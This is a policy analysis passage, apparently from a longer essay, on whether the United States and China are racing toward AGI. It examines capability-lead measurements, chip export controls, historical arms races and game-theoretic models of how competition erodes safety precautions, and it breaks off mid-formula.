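If the accusations are all true, they show that Chinese firms want models close to the frontier and will break American companies' rules to get them. That is as consistent with wanting to sell good models without paying for the research as it is with trying to reach AGI first. Distillation also works best for a follower, since it requires a better model to copy. Chan told the committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress, much of which came from real innovations that American researchers recognize.

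The army's aims are the hardest to establish. Janes, a publisher of defense intelligence, reports that the five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. Drones that coordinate an attack do not require AGI, so this is an ordinary arms race. A military programme aimed at AGI would need exclusive use of a very large cluster, and some leading researchers would probably stop publishing. No such signs are public, but this is only moderately reassuring because an army would try to hide them.

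### The race as a dangerous fiction

In a 2025 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the American story of a race with China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the central passage. He wrote that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story. He located the actual race to AGI mainly among American companies, as he did in his essay with Loke.

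His argument leaves open how much a winner would gain. AGI could bring its first owner enormous power even if only one country were pursuing it, but that country would have no need to hurry. His argument also implies that if the developers closest to AGI are nearly all American, Congress can slow all the American ones with a single law, and none of them would lose ground to the others. They could still lose ground to China if it entered the race.

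The best reply to the view that China is not racing toward AGI is that it could start late. DeepSeek took only four months to respond to OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would at some point recognize the importance of AGI. The Chinese government can direct its companies, so it could order them to pool their chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which opposes racing, says only that China does not "yet" appear determined to reach superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote before the five-year plan included a clause on general AI, and the supply of Chinese chips has grown since then.

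Governments may also hide their intentions. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders assumed the Americans were cheating too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons. A government might do that to protect a secret project, or because it feared the Americans would detain or recruit those leaders.

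An AGI project would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, at least while training requires huge clusters and power stations to run them. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralize computing power, which it considers necessary for a serious state-led effort. A new cluster takes a long time to build and is visible from space, but an order to reassign existing clusters could take effect within weeks, so there might be little warning.

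### Two misjudged rivals

American governments have twice raced against an opponent that was not racing. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, American experts believed that they were "again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent". Daniel Ellsberg, who was an analyst at RAND at the time, wrote this in his 2017 memoir, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) quotes. By his account, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961. A new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the number at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

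Khrushchev contributed to the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. A weak country may have good reason to look as if it is racing. The correction in 1961 came too late to halt the American build-up, and within a few years the Soviets were also building missiles in large numbers. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* finds a similar error in American views of Chinese AI, in which people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities.

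The Manhattan Project began with a reasonable fear that Germany might build an atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt of the danger in August 1939. Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort, partly because its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years. The Allies did not know this until late 1944, when investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project that winter, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. They tested the bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

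By then the project had other purposes, above all the war with Japan, so the false belief about Germany does not explain everything that followed. But the project does show that a sprint can continue after its original reason is gone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several of the scientists later blamed misjudgments of German and Soviet progress for the project's lack of caution. For example, its leaders accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

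In 1941 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and a German atomic monopoly would have been a disaster, so the decision to start may have been right even though its premise was wrong. Some American officials also underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting it to need about a decade to build a bomb. It tested one in August 1949, after four years. The Bulletin article therefore accepts that some sprints are justified, and recommends that governments gather better intelligence before starting one.

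### Which mistake costs more

Whether a country should race depends on how likely its rival is to be racing and how much harm a wrong guess would cause. Let R be the harm a country does by racing when its rival is not, and L the harm it suffers by holding back when its rival is racing, each compared with the outcome of the right choice. Racing is the better bet if the probability that the rival is racing exceeds R/(R + L). If L is three times R, any probability above 25 percent is enough. People who expect the winner to dominate the world think L is much larger than R, so they are ready to race on thin evidence that the rival is racing.

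But L depends on how soon the country would notice its mistake. Suppose Chinese developers needed a year to catch up after starting a sprint, and American intelligence detected the sprint after three months. The United States would have nine months to respond. If that reduced L to the size of R, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends spending heavily on such intelligence, on the grounds that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress.

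The errors also differ in how easily a government can discover them. A government that wrongly assumes there is no race will see evidence against its belief as soon as the rival's project becomes visible, but one that wrongly assumes a race may never discover its mistake, because its own sprint gives the rival a reason to start. Xiao, a Tsinghua University scholar, discusses this security dilemma in *Beyond the AI Race*. American chip controls may already have given China such a reason. Chan told Congress that the controls slowed Chinese developers in the short run but also set off a national effort to replace American chips, and that having its own chips would make it much easier for China to join a race to AGI later.

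## What a lead in capability is worth

If the winner of an AI race gained little, it would hardly matter whether China was competing. The gain would depend on how long the lead lasted and what the leader could do before a follower caught up.

### Measuring the lead

To measure a lead, researchers usually take the follower's best score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, and look up when the leader first reached that score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for models whose weights are published. On December 3, 2026, the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The figure of about three months therefore compares open models with closed ones. It applies to China and the United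 States only because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

The lag changes with every release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the same method and finds a gap of 9.8 months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, but 2.2 months for the company's later V4 Pro. Averages are steadier. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

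The gap is wider in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had found two recent Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which probably explains part of the difference. The newsletter Interconnects says Chinese developers probably focus slightly more on benchmarks, to appear close behind the leaders, but calls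 it naive to attribute their success to this.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, whereas a lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level. The two differ if one side is improving faster. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so it had grown by 0.8 of a doubling in those 4.4 months. For open models it doubled every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would reach the closed models' current level in 3.1 months. They would also overtake closed models within a year, which is a reason not to extrapolate far. Mozilla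 campaigns for open models, though its estimate of the gap is close to Epoch AI's.

The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released. If an American company holds a finished model for two months before release and a Chinese company holds one for two weeks, the real lead is about six weeks longer than the gap between their release dates. But a model with restricted access is not always more capable than a public one. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to verified organizations, but according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

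### From a lead to a decisive advantage

The argument that a lead of a few months could be enough to gain dominance starts with AI systems that do AI research. If they made progress ten times as fast, a leader three months ahead would have a system that the follower would have needed two and a half years to match at the old pace. Even if the follower began its own acceleration three months later and stayed three months behind, the difference in ability between the two systems would be far greater than it is today. The leader would then have to convert that difference into military or economic power before the follower caught up, and use that power to stop it from ever doing so.

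*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers what would happen once AI outperformed people at most tasks. More than half thought technological progress was at least as likely as not to become over ten times faster within five years. Even if research sped up that much, new inventions would still have to go through procurement and production.

The second step, in which the gap widens, fails if the follower can copy the leader. Theft is the quickest way. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, and that an AI model's weights are a file that a spy could steal. To prevent this, a company could cut its computers off from the internet and watch its staff closely, but some of the best researchers might refuse to work there. Followers can also narrow the gap without theft. When Moonshot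 released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributed the model's success to scaling up known ingredients such as data and algorithms, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Open release gives everyone access to what a follower achieves, but many can't make full use of it. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for running the model uses at least 64 specialized chips. Mozilla describes K3 as open, but says most of those who have the weights can't run it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the best open model of any size. A small country can therefore download K3 but may lack the hardware to use it on a large scale.

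### Turning ability into power

The political scientist James Fearon accepts that AGI could arrive but doubts that it would give a decisive advantage. In his paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a leader could dominate a nuclear-armed rival only by destroying all its nuclear weapons at once or by building a nearly perfect defense against them. To destroy the weapons, the leader would have to find every submarine, bomber and mobile launcher at the same moment, even if the rival added decoys, and thousands of machines would have to work as planned without a realistic rehearsal. A defense would have to stop more than missiles, since a country that feared a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

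He gives North Korea as an example of how little economic size matters once a country has nuclear weapons. Its economy is tiny beside America's, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. That would still be true if AGI made the American economy ten times larger.

Fearon allows some exceptions. The first country to use AGI in its targeting might seize territory its rival did not consider vital, and he discusses how better Chinese targeting could help an attack on Taiwan. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that we may understand a superintelligence's options about as well as gorillas understand ours. That is a fair reason for doubt, but it applies equally to predictions that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent. A larger limitation is that most countries have no nuclear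 weapons, so even if Fearon is right, a large lead could give its holder a great deal of power over them.

Armies are also slow to adopt what laboratories invent. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that certifying an AI model for the American military's secret networks can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. With delays that long, a three-month lead in the laboratory may never reach the battlefield. A government that believed it had a decisive weapon would no doubt speed up certification, but it would still have to decide whether to trust a system nobody had tested in war.

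Graylin also notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949. In that time the Soviet Union installed communist governments across much of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, so the monopoly did not let the United States dictate to its main rival. Someone who believes in a decisive AI advantage can answer that America had few bombs for most of the period and no wish to start another war, and that AI might offer ways to disarm a rival without killing millions of people. But the leader in AI would have only months to impose its will on a rival, compared with the four years the United States had.

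Hacking and code-breaking are different because software can be used the day it works. In December 2026, after AI-related advances in cryptography, American security agencies and eight technology companies called for a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, remarks that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if American closed models did not have a large lead. He has in mind that a lead gives defenders time. If only a few companies have the best hacking models for six months, they can help find and repair flaws before criminals have equally good tools. In some cases, that time is already short. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes.

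### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, widely through their economies, rather than by being first to invent them. That spread depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to particular businesses than on a few brilliant laboratories.

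One of his cases is the competition among industrial powers between about 1870 and 1914. Germany led the world in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the time. The United States was behind in chemicals but had a large supply of mechanical engineers, who helped spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and it became the leading economic power. Germany's chemical industry made fortunes, but its methods were of little use to makers of bicycles or sewing machines, who could all use machine tools.

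In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) apply the argument to AI. They write that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and banks, and that the gains come from fitting it into daily routines. They think China may be years ahead in this, partly because it uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. They also expect Western countries to need strict outside testing and protection for workers, since people who distrust AI will resist using it. If they are right, some safety rules would help a country compete on adoption even if those rules slowed the release of new models.

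Ding's theory weakens the race argument because it implies that a short lead in invention is nearly worthless. A country that adopts a technology over 30 years loses little by getting it three months late. But the theory draws on technologies that people had to install and learn to use. AI agents may increasingly do that work themselves, by rewriting a company's software or training its staff, so AI could be adopted much faster than machine tools were. The theory also applies better to economic power than to code-breaking, where one successful system may be enough. Klaassen and McDonald make a similar exception for certain military uses, where a few milliseconds may be decisive.

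### Whether chip controls preserve the lead

The main American policy for keeping the lead is to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Graylin thinks this policy has largely failed. He says the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while the United States kept tightening its controls.

The controls did not stop China from catching up, but they may still have had an effect, because without them the gap might have closed sooner or disappeared. Chinese developers complain that they lack computing power, and Klaassen and McDonald call chips China's principal constraint. Graylin grants that controls on chipmaking equipment have limited Chinese manufacturers in the short run, leaving them one to two generations behind, and that controls could gain time in a war. His main objection is that in the long term the controls drive China to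 make its own chips, an effect Chan also described, and so deprive America of its leverage.

Benchmarks may also miss much of the effect of chip controls. A developer needs many more chips to run a good model for millions of users than to train it. If AI systems came to do most AI research, the number of copies a country could run would matter as much as the quality of each. A country with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AI researchers, even if its rival's best model scored just as well. On this view, chip controls protect an advantage that Raschka's 93 days do not measure and that would become more valuable as research was automated.

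Washington has not applied the policy consistently. It decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The Chinese government then required companies to get approval before buying them, and Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggesting that none had been sold. Beijing, rather than Washington, kept the chips out of China, apparently because it valued independence more than a quick gain in computing power.

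Chip controls also don't stop a follower from training on the leader's answers. Less than a week after K3 appeared, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were doing this and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. The Japanese trade publication @IT reports in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* that 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter against restricting open models. A ban would have taken customers away from Chinese developers, but people around the world would still have had the weights they had already downloaded.

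### Spending a lead on safety

A lead might be valuable even if it never brought dominance, because the leader could use it to slow down, as Amodei argues. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment. How long the leader could slow down without losing its lead depends on which measurement of the lead is right. The table shows the effect of waits of 60 and 90 days, the range Amodei has proposed, assuming that the leader makes no progress while the follower continues at its usual pace.

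| Length of the lead | Share used by a 60-day wait | Share used by a 90-day wait | Lead remaining after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (best open model, December 2026) | 65% | 97% | 3 days |
| 4 months (average on Epoch AI's index) | 49% | 74% | about 1 month |
| 6 months (lower figure for cybersecurity) | 33% | 49% | about 3 months |
| 7 months (upper figure for cybersecurity) | 28% | 42% | about 4 months |

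A 90-day wait would use nearly all of a three-month lead but less than half of a six- or seven-month lead. A leader that started six months ahead would have three months left after one such wait, and a second would use nearly all of that unless the leader had pulled further ahead in between.

A pause could shrink the lead by less than the table suggests. A leader that pauses one dangerous step, such as letting a new model help to build its successor, can continue other work. If it also keeps the new model private, followers cannot copy the model's answers, so they may slow down as well. If thousands of AI systems were doing research, 90 days of safety work would achieve more, but a follower with similar systems would also make more progress in that time than it does now.

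A leader with time to spare may not use it for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would treat safety as an important goal, but that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. The leading developer may also have other uses for the time, such as winning customers. The argument works only if something commits the leader to using its lead for safety, whether a law, a contract or its own firm policy.

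### Sabotage and pre-emption

Trying to gain a decisive lead may be dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would let its owner overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. They argue that a rival who saw the project nearing completion would have reason to attack the data centers and chip factories first, because waiting would leave it at the winner's mercy. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. They cite a war game about a race to very advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

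A rival could steal the leader's results instead of attacking, but then the lead would not last. Katzke and Futerman see this as a dilemma for an American project, because China will keep pace if it can steal the results and may attack if it cannot. They find only three ways to avoid the danger of war. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might keep its progress secret, but that is unlikely for a project of that size. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning without an attack, but then the race would be too close for either side to take time for safety.

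The risk that a lead provokes an attack matters for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead long enough to allow time for safety work is also long enough to alarm the country behind. A lead of a few months in ordinary commercial models has not provoked an attack, so the danger presumably begins only when the follower believes that the leader's next step would be irreversible.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives three reasons why an attack may be unlikely even then: political leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and bombing the data centers of a nuclear power would risk a nuclear war. But it adds that the United States accepted such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis, and that an attack would become more likely if one side's AI research visibly accelerated.

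If Fearon is right that AGI cannot defeat a nuclear deterrent, winning the race is worth much less than Katzke and Futerman assume, and rivals have much less reason to attack. But Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, stresses that governments act on what they believe. They could attack because they feared a rival was about to gain the ability to disarm them, even if they were mistaken. Public statements can add to that fear. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 essay in which Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to gain military superiority and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

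## Models of how racing rewards cutting safety

A leader can use its lead to improve safety only if it did not sacrifice safety to get ahead. Economists and political scientists study that sacrifice with models in which a developer can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Researchers choose the inputs, so the models do not measure the real chance of an AI disaster. They are more useful for studying how circumstances, such as the number of rivals or how much each knows about the others, affect the temptation to cut safety.

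*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes one of the simplest models of how racing rewards cutting safety. The paper came out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016. Several later models extend it or depart from it.

### A race with a single trade-off

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent and resources. It is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

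A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety has more effect on who wins when μ, the maximum capability, is small. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. That seldom changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team with complete ones, whatever their capabilities.

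Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many teams there are. Each time the cut turns a defeat into a victory, the team gets s instead of s(1 − e), a gain of es. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/μ. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. In a Nash equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

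es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams take complete precautions.

With five teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, the formula gives a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Adding teams raises the risk because a team gains as much as before from cutting safety but has less to lose, since it would rarely win against many rivals anyway.

All five teams would prefer a race in which everyone was fully careful. Each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.08 to 0.2. But in such a race, a team that gave up a little safety would gain 0.5 in expected payoff per unit of safety given up and lose only 0.2. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each team has an incentive to cut safety even though all of them would prefer that none did.

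### What the teams know about each other

Next, let each team know its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. The most capable team now wins, and a team wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Suppose that every team sets its safety in proportion to its capability, s = kx, so that its score is (1 − k)x. Cutting safety by ε then helps a team as much as an extra ε/(1 − k) of capability would. The gain and the cost of the cut are equal when

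ekx × (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/((1 − k)μⁿ⁻¹) = (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹

Nearly everything cancels, leaving ek(n − 1) = 1 − k. The safety level is therefore

s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. The winner's capability is on average nμ/(n + 1), so as long as μ is no larger than en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

Finally, let every team know everyone's capability. Only the gap Δ between the best team and the second best now matters. If the best team chooses safety s, the second can overtake it by going just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e). It accepts defeat as long as es is no more than Δ, so the best team can afford a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is at least e. To get the overall chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average 1 − Δ/e over all possible gaps. When μ is at least e, the result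 is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk of disaster wherever there was any. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities raises it. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor the other's take complete precautions. If each learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises to one third, and if each also learns the other's, it rises to five twelfths.

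A team's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins. A team that knows nothing about capabilities, including its own, thinks it has an average chance of winning, so it has reason to take precautions. A team that knows it is weak expects to lose and has little reason to take them. Strong teams are not cautious enough to offset this. In the two-team race with full enmity, both teams take complete precautions when they know nothing about capabilities. Once a team knows its own capability, it takes complete precautions only if that capability is the highest possible, and a team of capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25.

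When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. If the capability gap is 0.1 and enmity is full, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent, even if both teams are highly capable. Two such teams would have been careful if neither had known how close the other was. The difference in risk grows as capability becomes more important. At μ = 10, two teams with full enmity have a 1.3 percent chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and 9.7 percent if each knows both. The risk is lower when each knows only its own because a disaster then requires both teams to be weak, which happens much less often than the two being close.

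Private knowledge can become more dangerous than public knowledge when capability matters little and the teams are less hostile. With two teams and both the weight of capability (μ) and the level of hostility (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent under public knowledge and 78 percent under private knowledge. Ignorance is still safest, at 50 percent.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams were close to the state of ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more. They can compare benchmark scores, except for those of rivals' unreleased models, so they are probably between the private-information and public-information cases.

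### When a small lead does not settle the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Research is usually less predictable than that, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the assumption with a chance of winning that grows with a state's lead. For two states whose scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

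e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 62 percent of the time at m = 5 and 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's with two teams.

The warning against public knowledge holds only in decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the risk for capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, the decisiveness of the race, was above about 6. At that level, a state that is 0.1 ahead in capability wins about 65 percent of the time. Below it, public knowledge was safer.

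Public knowledge of each state's capability has two opposing effects. States that learn they are nearly level cut precautions to get ahead, whereas states that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to do so, because the one behind is unlikely to overtake the leader. If luck plays a large part, a small cut in safety no longer secures victory even in a close race, so the first effect quickly weakens. Without public knowledge, weak states keep taking risks and sometimes win by luck. In this model, too, complete ignorance was never more dangerous than private knowledge.

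It is hard to say whether AI is a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when a field is new and high when a technology improves on an earlier one in known steps. AI developers have made much of their recent progress by scaling up familiar ingredients, which suggests high decisiveness, but they also keep overtaking one another, which suggests that a small lead has little effect on who wins. Developers' beliefs also matter, because a company that is certain the next breakthrough will go to whoever is slightly ahead has more reason to skip a test than one that thinks the outcome depends on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could add to the danger.

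Their account of the atomic bomb fits this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published their results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work much better, and they spent heavily on it and put less weight on safety. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made its government hurry in any case.

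They also sort four historical cases by how close the rivals were and whether they knew it. Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States rushed to follow. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons openly accept that they are far behind and stay out. The United States raced to build missiles because it wrongly believed it was behind. The cases match the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it and differ in many other ways. A satellite launch, for example, carried almost no danger for the rest of the world.

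Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the original model's assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This matters for AI because a developer that is about to lose the race can also lose control of a dangerous system. In their version, the winner's precautions account for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. If neither state knows its capability, this multiplies the safety level each would choose by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η), where η is enmity. With equal shares and an enmity of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.55, so each state cuts its precautions by up to 45 percent. Each has less reason to take precautions because they now provide half of overall safety even when its enemy wins, and only half when it wins itself.

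Enmity in these models is high when losing would be very harmful, whether or not the rivals hate each other. Even bitter rivals therefore have little reason to cut corners to build a slightly better tank. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that can deploy a technology before learning to control it, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival holds off deploying it unless it catches up with the leader. Whether AI is more like a tank or an atomic bomb depends on how much power a lead would bring, and so does the case for racing.

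### Whether more rivals make a race more dangerous

In Armstrong's model, adding teams always raises the risk of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or if every team knows them all. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. At μ = 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams but 0.5 percent with five, because all five are unlikely to be weak.

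Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of disaster once AGI arrives increases. If a single company employs all 100 researchers in an industry and moves ten from safety to speed, its only gain is finishing sooner. If five companies employ 20 each, a company that moves two researchers from safety to speed also improves its chance of beating its rivals. All five have this incentive, but if they all act on it, none improves its chance of winning.

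In the model, giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it also makes AGI safer when it arrives, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Beyond a critical number of firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore reduce safety when there are few firms and improve it when there are many. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three authors work, Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

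A year earlier, one of the three, Polborn (2025), had reached a different result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. He models players who choose how few restrictions to put on their technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any player passes an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Competition makes the players reckless, but two rivals are usually worse than five, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins in a crowded contest. By his formula, two is the worst number whenever the most reckless player values victory less than it fears catastrophe. If that player values victory ten times as much as it fears catastrophe, five rivals are more reckless than two.

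The models disagree about how the number of competitors affects safety because they make different assumptions about whether a losing team can cause a disaster. In Armstrong's model, a team's carelessness does harm only if the team wins, so a team with many rivals has little reason to be careful. In Polborn's, a careless player can destroy everyone even if it loses, so its reason to be careful weakens less as rivals join. That reason still weakens considerably when players value victory highly, which is why five rivals can then be more reckless than two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also include the division of resources among firms, which leaves each firm less to spend on safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the contest for the prize from the hazard externality, the part of the danger from one company's speed that falls on others, and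 also finds that each company races harder when there are more of them. The number of frontier developers is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows how they would cause a disaster and who pays for their safety work.

Polborn's model also implies that, with any number of players, the most reckless one determines the level of risk for all, even if the others care much more about avoiding catastrophe. The model assumes that only the loosest restrictions affect the danger. Once one player has accepted a certain risk, a stricter player gives up strength without making anyone safer, so it matches the first. In the model, a cautious company therefore cannot reduce the danger by its own restraint while a less cautious rival goes ahead. If each developer's system instead adds its own separate danger, restraint by one of them does some good.

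### Racing at an expected loss

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, racing continues above the critical number of firms even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there. AI executives who keep racing may therefore believe their own warnings, although people sometimes infer that they can't.

Suppose that success is worth 10 to the winner, that a catastrophe means a loss of 20 for everyone, and that the two are equally likely. Even the winner then has an expected loss of 5. If its rivals will build AGI regardless, a company that stays out still faces a half chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 10. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of being the winner, its expected loss falls to 9. It therefore joins, though it would prefer that nobody build AGI. An executive in that position could sincerely ask for a law that bound everyone.

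*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result by comparing the two players' payoffs at the moment of deployment. The leader's payoff, from the formula given earlier, contains the expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D. So does the follower's:

F = πSV − (1 − π)D

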